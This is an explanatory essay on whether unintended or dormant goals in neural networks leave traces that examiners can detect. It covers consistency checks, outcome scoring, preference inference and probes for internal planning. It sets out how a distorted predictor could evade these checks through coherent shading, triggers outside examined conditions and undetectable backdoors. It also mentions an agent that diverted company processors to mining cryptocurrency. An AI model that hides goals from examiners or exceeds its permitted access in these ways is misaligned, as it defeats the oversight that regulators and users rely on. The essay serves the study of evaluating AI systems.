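# The premise that goals in a neural network must leave detectable traces

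## What the premise claims and where it is relied on

A neural network can end up with goals that nobody meant to give it, and researchers have built checks to find out whether a particular network has any. Many of these checks rest on the premise that a network with a goal must differ from one without it in some way that the person or program doing the checking can notice. If that premise is false, a clean result is weaker evidence that the network has no unintended goals.

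Suppose a laboratory has trained a predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a given statement is true, and wants to sell it to a medicines regulator. The laboratory's staff asked the predictor thousands of related questions and found no contradictions in its answers. They searched inside the network for signs of planning and found none, and they saw nothing unusual when they recorded its internal activity in ordinary use. They conclude that the predictor has no goals of its own, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe them. The conclusion could be false even if all of these observations are accurate.

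A neural network is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Once training is over, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples, scores its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so there is no way to look up what a given weight is for.

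A goal is an outcome toward which the training process, or a calculation inside the network, has selected the system's outputs across varied circumstances. The requirement of varied circumstances helps distinguish a goal from a bias, such as overrating every drug by five percentage points. A predictor that overrates one manufacturer's drugs, underrates competing drugs, and does neither when no approval is at stake has something that can reasonably be called a goal. The network need not want or be aware of anything to have a goal in this sense.

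A network may have a dormant objective, which influences outputs only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, or a sign that the examination is over.

### Existence, findability, coverage

A trace is a difference in behaviour, weights or activations between a network with a goal and a comparable network without it. The laboratory can conclude that there is no goal from finding no trace only if three claims hold. The first is that a goal would leave a trace of the kind the staff looked for (existence). The second is that an examiner with realistic time, computing power and access could find that trace (findability). The third is that the trace would show under the conditions the staff examined (coverage).

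Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Take the regulator's predictor again, and suppose that it does favour one manufacturer.

- **Existence fails.** The staff have an excellent method for detecting planning and run it on questions about this manufacturer. But the predictor does no planning. Training has left it with a mass of habits, each raising one sort of estimate or lowering another, which together get the drugs approved.
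- **Findability fails.** The favouritism does leave a mark: estimates for these drugs come out three points too high, and the staff ask exactly the right questions. Nobody knows the true probabilities, though, so the answers look like ordinary estimates, and the weights responsible sit among billions of others.
- **Coverage fails.** The estimates are forty points too high, which anyone would notice, but only when an application carries a filing date later than the examination. Every question the staff asked carried an earlier one.

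More effort cannot always fix the second failure. Cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors (hidden properties that let particular inputs change a network's output), no feasible computation can distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one.

The weakest form of the claim, that a goal leaves some trace, is close to true by definition. A supposed goal that made no difference to any output under any circumstances would not be a goal. But this gives an examiner almost nothing to work with, because the difference could be anywhere, and it might not appear in the answer to any question that anyone asks. The checks need the stronger claim that a goal would leave the particular trace the method is built to detect.

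Coverage is also a bigger problem for some checks than for others. A dormant objective is always in the weights, but it affects behaviour and activations only when its trigger is present. Examining the weights therefore avoids the coverage problem but makes findability a problem, because a purpose is harder to identify from raw weights than from behaviour or activations.

### The traces that examiners expect

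Inconsistent answers are the easiest trace to look for, because the examiner needs only black-box access, the ability to ask questions and read the replies. The reasoning is that a predictor which distorts some answers to serve an outcome must either distort all the related answers to match or contradict itself. Consistency tests look for such contradictions, such as a predictor giving a 90% chance that a drug is safe and a 25% chance that the same drug is unsafe.

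A second expectation is that a network pursuing an outcome must contain a search mechanism that represents options, predicts where they lead, and chooses among them. An examiner needs white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, to look for this mechanism. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move step by step through a grid of text characters toward a target square, and compared its moves with the best possible route. They then trained probes on its activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the target's location, as well as plans several moves long.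 For this model and this task, there was internal structure to find. But the researchers knew what to train their probes to read because they had set the task, whereas someone looking for an unknown goal would not have the labels needed to train such probes.

Arghal and colleagues also explain why behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals. An agent that fails to reach an outcome may be pursuing it but unable to reach it. A system with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as doing so serves those goals. Their experiment shows that behaviour can also suggest a goal the agent may not have. In one variant, they left a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. An observer who saw only those moves might credit the agent with a goal of collecting keys, when the key may have been only a distraction.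 So even if every goal must leave a trace, a trace alone does not establish a goal.

The third expected trace is unusual activations. If a goal acts only on certain inputs, the network should compute something on those inputs that it does not normally compute. An anomaly detector learns what activations look like in ordinary use and flags any that differ. It usually checks each input as the network processes it, unlike a static check, which examines the network once, as a whole.

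Some of the most direct evidence of what a goal looks like in a network's activations comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four sub-tasks and found that it encodes the one it will do next in 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. From those heads they could extract a legible description of the next sub-task about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time by the indentation, three tokens (small units of text) before the relevant code began. When they copied the encoding into a program in a different language, the model usually carried out the same operation there, in different code. So in this model, a goal stated in the prompt leaves a trace that appears before the action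 and helps to cause it.

When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model did the next sub-task about as well as before. Its performance fell sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. An examiner who disables a suspicious component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that it was idle, because others may do the same job. The researchers also propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description, comparing it with the code written so far, and working out what remains, rather than storing the sub-goal. This finding does not transfer directly to a hidden goal, which would have no task description to re-read, but it suggests that an examiner should not count on finding a goal as a lasting object in one place.

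### Scientist AI and implicit agency

The premise matters a great deal for one line of safety research, which aims to build very capable AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A goal in such a predictor would be dangerous even though it only outputs numbers, because people and other machines act on them.

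The 2025 proposal breaks agency into three "pillars": affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness, and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues argue that the worst dangers require all three, and they set out to eliminate goal-directedness and restrict affordances while keeping intelligence. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to fit its data is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives a class double weight has a preference.

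According to the 2025 proposal, a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, so an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. Scientist AI is meant to answer each query with no memory of earlier ones. This would hamper plans that depend on remembering previous steps. It does less to rule out goals in general, because the weights persist between queries, and a preference fixed in the weights needs no other memory. The favouritism of the regulator's predictor could work entirely this way. Finding that a network is stateless should therefore not be taken to show that it has no goal.

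The fullest account of the predictor is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI. It describes a network that approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a prior and a fixed body of data. Two features of the training are meant to keep the network free of goals. First, the training data separate established facts from records of what people have asserted, so that the network learns to explain people's aims without adopting them. Second, no part of the training process may reward or select a predictor for what happens in the world once its answers are in use.

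They hope to avoid "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. LawZero's plain-language essay *Goals Without Authors* contrasts it with explicit agency, where engineers wrap a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done, and anyone can inspect the loop. Implicit agency is in what the network has learned. The essay attributes it to two stages of training: imitation of text by people who have goals, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. One of its examples is an AI agent at Alibaba that opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. The company's cybersecurity department caught it through traces in the company's systems, but only after the agent had acted.

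Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that implicit agency "may not even be detectable through the system's stated outputs". Yet their argument relies on the premise in at least two places. They hold that intention has a recognisable statistical signature, because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. Such a signature plausibly exists for difficult outcomes, but it helps a regulator less than it seems to. It appears only after many answers have had their effect, and the regulator must decide before then, without knowing which outcome to watch for.

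The premise appears again in their reply to an objection about hidden knowledge. Their design includes an Explainer, which proposes statements in ordinary language that are relevant to a query, for the predictor to evaluate. They argue that a dangerous optimiser hidden in the weights would either have to show up in these explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions. The first alternative covers only what the network can put into words, and they acknowledge that some internal representations might never surface that way. The second is hard to check because the predictions are wrong relative to the Bayesian posterior, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly, so an examiner cannot simply compare the predictor's answers with the right ones. The training loss measures the overall size of the disagreement, but two predictors with the same loss can err in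 quite different places, and only one of them may be dangerous. Fornasiere and colleagues make the milder claim that the design should make goals "harder to hide, and easier to discover", which they offer as an expectation about a system still under construction.

LawZero's safety case therefore depends mainly on training. Its central theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that inspection can add little. They call their formal requirement on training hard to certify from black-box behaviour, and they note that empirical searches could refute the claim of rarity but not establish it. They also limit the case to the predictor itself. A developer can still build an agent around a goal-free predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent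 would do next and carrying out the answer, so even a correct finding that the network has no goals would not show that the whole system has none.

### The order of the questions

For each check, the regulator would do best to ask first which trace it looked for and whether the goal of concern would have to leave that trace. A consistency test, for example, reveals little about a goal that keeps the network's answers consistent. The next questions are whether anyone with the laboratory's access and computing budget could have found the trace, and whether the method has ever found a deliberately planted goal. The answer depends partly on where a goal might have come from, because someone who plants a goal can also work to conceal it, so the regulator should then ask who and what shaped the weights. After that, the regulator should ask which inputs the staff used, whether anyone is monitoring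 the network in service, and which conditions the examination could not reproduce. The last question is how far the clean result should lower the regulator's suspicion. The number of checks passed is a poor guide to this, because three checks that all depend on the same trace or the same set of questions may provide little more evidence than one.

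## Testing whether the network's answers are consistent

Consistency tests rely on the difficulty of shading one answer to steer a decision without contradicting the related ones.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, described one way such shading could arise. If training rewarded a predictor for low error after deployment, it could learn to bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power, which would reduce its later errors. In a plainer case, the regulator's predictor might understate the chance that one manufacturer's drug causes liver injury. It would also face questions about whether the drug is free of that side effect, whether it injures patients over 60, and whether the manufacturer will withdraw it. Ten yes-or-no statements can be true or false in up to 1,024 combinations, and to be consistent, all the predictor's answers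 must fit a single probability distribution over them.

How hard that is depends on where in the network the shading happens. A network might compute honest estimates and then alter the ones that matter. It would have to alter every related answer by the right amount, in separate runs with no memory of each other. Mistakes seem likely, and consistency tests are useful for catching them. But a network might instead calculate every answer from a distorted picture of the drug. Its answers would then agree with no extra effort, so consistency tests would be nearly useless.

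### How the test works

The examiner takes a set of questions, writes logically related ones, puts each to the predictor in a separate session, and measures how far the answers break the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this procedure with ten checks. Five of them look like this when applied to a drug:

| Check | What probability theory requires | Example |
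|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The drug causes liver injury; it does not |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | "Liver injury"; "damage to the liver" |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Fatal liver injury cannot be likelier than liver injury |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Injury, and withdrawal of the drug if there is injury |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Injury, with and without a warning sign in an earlier trial |

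Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had a language model write the related questions, and used a separate model call to reject sets whose logic was wrong. Most forecasters in the study answered 500 sets of questions per check.

No real forecaster passes such checks exactly, so the examiner needs to measure how bad a violation is. Paleka and colleagues treat the stated probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. For a statement with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, that profit is −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)). They count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly what answers of 50% and 60% produce. A predictor that gives a 90% chance that a drug is safe and a 25% chance that it is unsafe scores about 0.04.

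The examiner should also vary what appears to depend on the answer. The chance that a drug causes liver injury is the same whether the question comes from a regulator with an application pending or from a student writing an essay. If the estimate falls whenever an approval is at stake, the examiner has found an inconsistency that a fixed set of neutral questions would miss. Finally, the examiner should wait until the outcomes of some questions are known and score the answers against them.

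### A distortion that passes every consistency test

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti for AI systems. Under this theorem, a finite set of stated probabilities offers no guaranteed profit to a bettor if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. A computer can check this with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and needs no information about which events occurred. Because the condition works in both directions, a set of answers that passes this check will also pass any other test of coherence.

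But the theorem guarantees only that *some* distribution fits, and that distribution may not be honest or sensible. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Let A be the statement that the drug causes serious liver injury in its first year on sale, and B the statement that the manufacturer withdraws it that year. Suppose the first row below gives the honest probabilities.

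| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Only P(A) shaded | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Whole distribution shaded | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | Yes |

In the second row, the predictor has lowered P(A) and left its other answers unchanged. Its answers now imply that "injury and withdrawal" is three times as likely as injury, which is impossible. A bettor could buy a one-dollar bet on A for 5 cents, sell a one-dollar bet on "A and B" for 15 cents, and keep at least 10 cents whatever happened.

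The third row contains the same lie about A, the figure 0.05, but no consistency test can find it. Dividing the probability of every scenario in which the drug causes injury by six, then scaling up all the other scenarios so that the total is still one, produces this row. The result is still a probability distribution, so all answers calculated from it will agree with each other, including answers to questions the examiner has not thought of. This goal therefore leaves no contradictions to detect, and the existence part of the premise fails for that kind of trace.

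A coherent distortion has to change related answers too, which gives the examiner a little evidence. Suppose the honest chance of withdrawal without liver injury is 0.10, which makes the honest chance of withdrawal overall 0.22. The shaded distribution lowers the overall chance to 0.12. An examiner who knew from past records that manufacturers withdraw about 22% of comparable drugs would notice the difference. But the predictor could keep the overall figure at 0.22 by raising the chance of withdrawal without injury to about 0.21. Its answers would still be coherent, and the error would now be in the answer to a question for which the examiner may have no records.

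Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated underestimation of this kind is rare among the networks that training could produce. That claim is about where distortions come from, so a consistency test cannot check it.

### Scoring the answers against what happened

Outcomes can expose a coherent distortion, because the world does not follow the shaded probabilities. The logarithmic score charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of A is 0.30, a forecaster who says 0.30 pays 0.61 nats per question on average (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A forecaster who says 0.05 pays 0.93. The shading therefore costs

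0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.32 nats per resolved question.

The penalty for giving the shaded figure converts directly into evidence against it. The odds in favour of the honest figure over the shaded one multiply by six each time the event happens and shrink by about a quarter each time it does not. Evidence of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or about 3 nats, which about ten independent questions of this kind supply on average. If three of the ten events occur, the odds come to about 25 to 1. With so few questions, though, there is about a 15% chance that one event or none will occur, and the evidence will then favour the shaded figure.

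The estimate of ten questions assumes that the predictor shades all of them. If it shades one question in 10,000, the examiner needs about 90,000 resolved questions to collect enough shaded ones. Paleka and colleagues scored their forecasters on 242 resolved questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, and a set of that size would probably contain no shaded questions. An examiner who suspects a particular goal can choose questions on which shading would most advance that goal. If the guess is right, the number needed falls back towards ten. If the goal affects answers only under a condition that none of the questions meets, scoring will not detect it.

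Even 90,000 is optimistic, because the calculation compares the predictor with a forecaster known to be honest, and the examiner may not have one. Without one, the examiner can pool all the events that the predictor rated at 5% and count how many happened. If one ordinary question in twenty also gets an honest 5%, shading one question in 10,000 raises the observed rate from 5% to about 5.05%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after something like 15 million questions.

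Pooling answers in this way measures calibration, which is whether events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. Another weakness of calibration as a test for goals is that a strategic predictor can sometimes get a lower expected calibration error than a truthful one. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves this for any calibration measure that meets even a weak requirement for telling calibrated reports from miscalibrated ones. The logarithmic score avoids the problem because it is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the honest probability. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), is also strictly proper.

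These scores can only be computed on questions that resolve. This is a serious limitation for the regulator because the predictor's answers help to decide which questions those are. If the predictor overstates the danger of a competitor's drug and the regulator refuses the application, nobody takes the drug or learns how many patients it would have harmed. If it understates the danger of the favoured drug and the regulator approves it, the question resolves, but only after patients have taken the drug. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that examiners could compare forecasters without waiting. Consistency checks are useful for that, but they cannot replace the missing outcomes when the predictor's distorted answers are consistent with one another.

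### Contradictions without a goal

A consistency test can miss a goal that produces no contradictions. False positives are at least as common, because ordinary language models often contradict themselves in ways that can be explained without a hidden goal.

In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. Newer models still have the problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The probabilities it gave for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). That is close to the 25-point shading in the example above, even though nobody suspects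 GPT-5.1 of favouring an outcome.

Andrews and Sarkar ran the broadest comparison. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each question in a separate session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On the same scale, the incoherent row of the liver-injury example scores 0.05. The comparison is rough, because the measure depends on which questions the examiner asks, but it suggests that a 25-point lie would stand out in the most coherent model's answers and disappear among the ordinary contradictions of the least coherent one.

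Random variation between runs does not fully explain these contradictions. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only a little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) offers a better explanation. Filbry and colleagues gave three models sets of related forecasting questions, once in separate chats and once within a single conversation. In separate chats, for almost every combination of model and probability law, the answers to more than half of the sets broke the law. Within one conversation, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws but have no lasting, shared representation to draw on across chats.

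A model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones fit, whether or not the earlier ones were honest. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost vanished. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly reports excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency checks across the possible outcomes of one event. The regulator should therefore ask whether the laboratory put its thousands of questions in separate sessions, and give little weight to consistent answers if it did not.

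Varying the apparent stakes also produces false alarms. When Andrews and Sarkar added a short note to their questions saying that the person asking had about 10% of their savings in the company, incoherence rose significantly. It also rose significantly when the note said that the person had drunk coffee that morning, so the first result doesn't by itself show that the model was adjusting its forecasts to the user's interests. As a control, the examiner should compare the effect of a note about stakes with the effect of an equally irrelevant note that doesn't mention them.

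The direction of the errors is more informative than their size. If a predictor lowers its estimates of harm for one manufacturer by three points but doesn't change the matching estimates of "no harm", the pairs will add up to 97% on average instead of 100%. With scatter as large as Yuan and colleagues found, it would take roughly 200 independent pairs to detect this shortfall at two standard errors. The examiner would then have to run the same questions with other manufacturers' names, because models can also lean in one direction for reasons unrelated to the manufacturer, such as a general reluctance to answer yes. A lean that favors one company across differently worded questions would be much harder to dismiss than many scattered contradictions.

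Consistency is some evidence of competence. Across the 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the conditional check were correlated with worse Brier scores (0.92 and 0.71 on their two sets of questions), while results for the negation check were mixed. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct and well-judged forecasts of news events, and the models' long-range predictions became more consistent. But all this evidence comes from models that were trying to answer well or had been trained to. It gives no reason to expect that a capable predictor with a distorted picture of one drug would score badly on consistency checks.

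Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. They also built a forecaster that corrected its answers by betting related ones against each other. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts after it had made them. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Using a language model with no special training for the task also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the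 Brier score by 9.3%.

A laboratory that applies a step like this before the examination removes the trace that the examination is meant to detect, perhaps without intending to hide anything. Something similar may happen during training. Bengio and colleagues say that removing inconsistencies drives the training of their predictor. If that training works, the predictor will do well on consistency tests, and the result will mainly confirm that the training met its objective.

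### Whether errors can reveal a goal

Suppose the examiner has gathered enough outcomes to be sure that the predictor understates the risks of one manufacturer's drugs. To conclude that the predictor favours the manufacturer, the examiner still needs an assumption that doesn't follow from the answers, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

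Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to any system. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what it values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So an agent's behaviour alone cannot determine its values, even if the observer knows what it would do in every situation.

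Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the wrong ones, because these are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. One wrong explanation has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that carries out the observed behaviour. Another has a reward for doing exactly what the agent does and a planner that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program about the same length.

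The answers from the regulator's predictor therefore fit at least three accounts: it favours the manufacturer and is good at helping it, it opposes the manufacturer but reliably picks the least effective way of harming it, or it has no goal and simply gives these answers. The third account fits any record, so the laboratory can always claim that a suspicious pattern is a quirk.

The usual reply is that everyone reasons from assumptions, and that modest ones narrow the choice a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. They note that program length depends on the programming language, and that in a contrived language the right explanation could be the shortest. They argue informally, without proof, that the reasonable explanation is complicated. They also observe that people constantly judge each other's aims and often agree, which they attribute to shared assumptions about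 what people value and how rationally they act. They conclude that an observer has to add such assumptions, and they hope that a few will be enough.

If the predictor estimates liver risks accurately for every other company's drugs, the examiner can reasonably assume that it has the same skill when the favoured company's name appears. Incompetence is then a poor explanation for its errors on that company's drugs, and the idea that it opposes the manufacturer but always fails is a worse one. This seems enough to justify suspicion, and a regulator can reject the predictor for a 25-point error without first settling its motives. The assumption is less helpful when the test finds no inconsistency, because the examiner then has no errors to explain.

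Tests of systems that act as well as predict rely on a similar assumption. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a nearly rational decision maker with a model's stated probabilities could make the same choices as the model. If not, the stated probabilities are probably not the ones that drive the model's actions. The test could expose an agent that reports one estimate of harm and acts on another, but only if we assume the agent is nearly rational. It does not apply to a pure predictor, which makes no choices to compare with its answers.

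Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour. Two networks can give identical answers to every question even though one calculates which answer would lead to an approval and the other follows many fixed habits. An examiner with white-box access can try to tell them apart by looking at how each one reaches its answers.

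## Looking for search and planning inside the network

The laboratory's staff searched the predictor for signs of planning and found none. This result counts against a hidden goal only if pursuing a goal requires planning. Planning may not be required, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, gives the example of two sorting algorithms, quicksort and bubble sort, which put any list in the same order but go through different steps.

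### Goals without a search

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* turns this question into a conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Neither "agent-like behaviour" nor "agent-like architecture" has an agreed definition. Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a world model and a goal, and search possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

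The standard objection is that a lookup table can have a goal without planning. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, counting the empty board and finished games. A programmer can write a program that explores every continuation from each position and records the best move in a table, then discard the program and keep the table. A player who follows the table plays perfectly and needs only one lookup per move. Nothing in the table represents options or predicts where they lead, so an examiner who looked for planning would correctly report that there was none. But the moves are still selected to bring about a win in varied circumstances, so the table has a goal.

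Garrabrant anticipated this objection and replied that a giant table is not directly a counterexample, because using an agent-like architecture may be the only way to produce one. In his longer version of the conjecture, the architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The tic-tac-toe table fits this version because the discarded program did the search. The reply may save the conjecture, but it makes it much less useful to an examiner. Training is itself a search through possible weights, so a trained network could satisfy the longer version without doing any search of its own.

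A table of moves is feasible for tic-tac-toe only because the game is so small. Chess has something like 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and no network could store a move for each. A network that plays chess well must use rules that cover many positions at once, such as look-ahead or a large collection of rules of thumb. The regulator's predictor could use a very short rule that lowers the estimate of harm when a certain manufacturer's name appears. That is much simpler than searching over the consequences of each answer, so limits on the network's size are no reason to expect a search here.

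Dovetail argues that agent structure makes a system dangerous because it lets the system keep behaving like an agent on new inputs. If the conjecture is false, some systems could perform well in many environments without having that structure, and they would be safer. The table, for example, has no entries for a four-by-four board, whereas a search program could still play. Similarly, a predictor with only fixed habits could not work out a new way to help the manufacturer after the regulator changed its procedures. The staff's finding, if correct, is some reassurance about that case, but little about the applications the regulator is reviewing now, because fixed habits are enough to get those approved.

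### What competence guarantees

The best theorems in favour of internal structure concern world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent has at least two actions, which move the environment between states with fixed probabilities. It can see the current state in full and get from any state to any other. Each of its goals combines up to *n* sub-goals. For example, a goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

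Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of any such agent determine the environment's transition probabilities approximately. If an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*, an observer can recover *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent handles goals with up to 51 sub-goals as well as possible. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.14.

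The proof also gives a method for recovering the model. The observer offers the agent an either-or goal, for example that a transition should occur at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or more than *k* times. A competent agent pursues the more likely alternative, so its first action shows which one that is. The observer can estimate the transition's probability by varying *k* and noting where the agent's choice switches.

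Few real agents would meet the theorem's standard of competence on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but a simplified version of the recipe still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent does well on average across a suitable family of prediction tasks, its memory must distinguish between situations that call for different predictions.

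These results don't rule out a lookup table. The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any architecture, and the recipe uses only the agent's choices, so an enormous table with the right action for every situation and goal would also "contain" a world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan. They also criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must model it. In their reading, it proves only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and a controller that does the same thing in every state meets that condition.

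A world model is also not a goal. An agent plans by combining a world model with a goal to derive its actions. The recipe instead derives the world model from the agent's actions and a goal the observer already knows. The regulator's examiner has the answers and wants to know whether there is a goal behind them, so the recipe requires as input what the examiner is trying to find.

An honest predictor needs a world model as much as a dishonest one does. To estimate the chance of liver injury, it must represent how the drug affects the liver. To estimate the chance of withdrawal, it must represent how manufacturers and regulators respond to bad news. A predictor with the goal of securing an approval would use the same facts, so finding them represented in the network is almost no evidence of a goal.

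The guarantee does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. They constructed an agent that is optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are. A predictor that slants its answers one at a time, with no sequence of sub-goals, would not have to contain the structure that the main theorem guarantees.

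### Look-ahead in a chess network

Experiments have produced more direct evidence of planning than the theorems can. In 2024 the clearest case was a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines the network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million parameters and picks a move in a single pass, keeping separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

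From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a smaller network could not. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first, and measured how far the correct move's probability fell. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player would move on the turn after this one typically had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. On the log-odds scale, that was more than three times the effect of patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle.

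Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. The network has about 1.5 million attention values. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of them in that head to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

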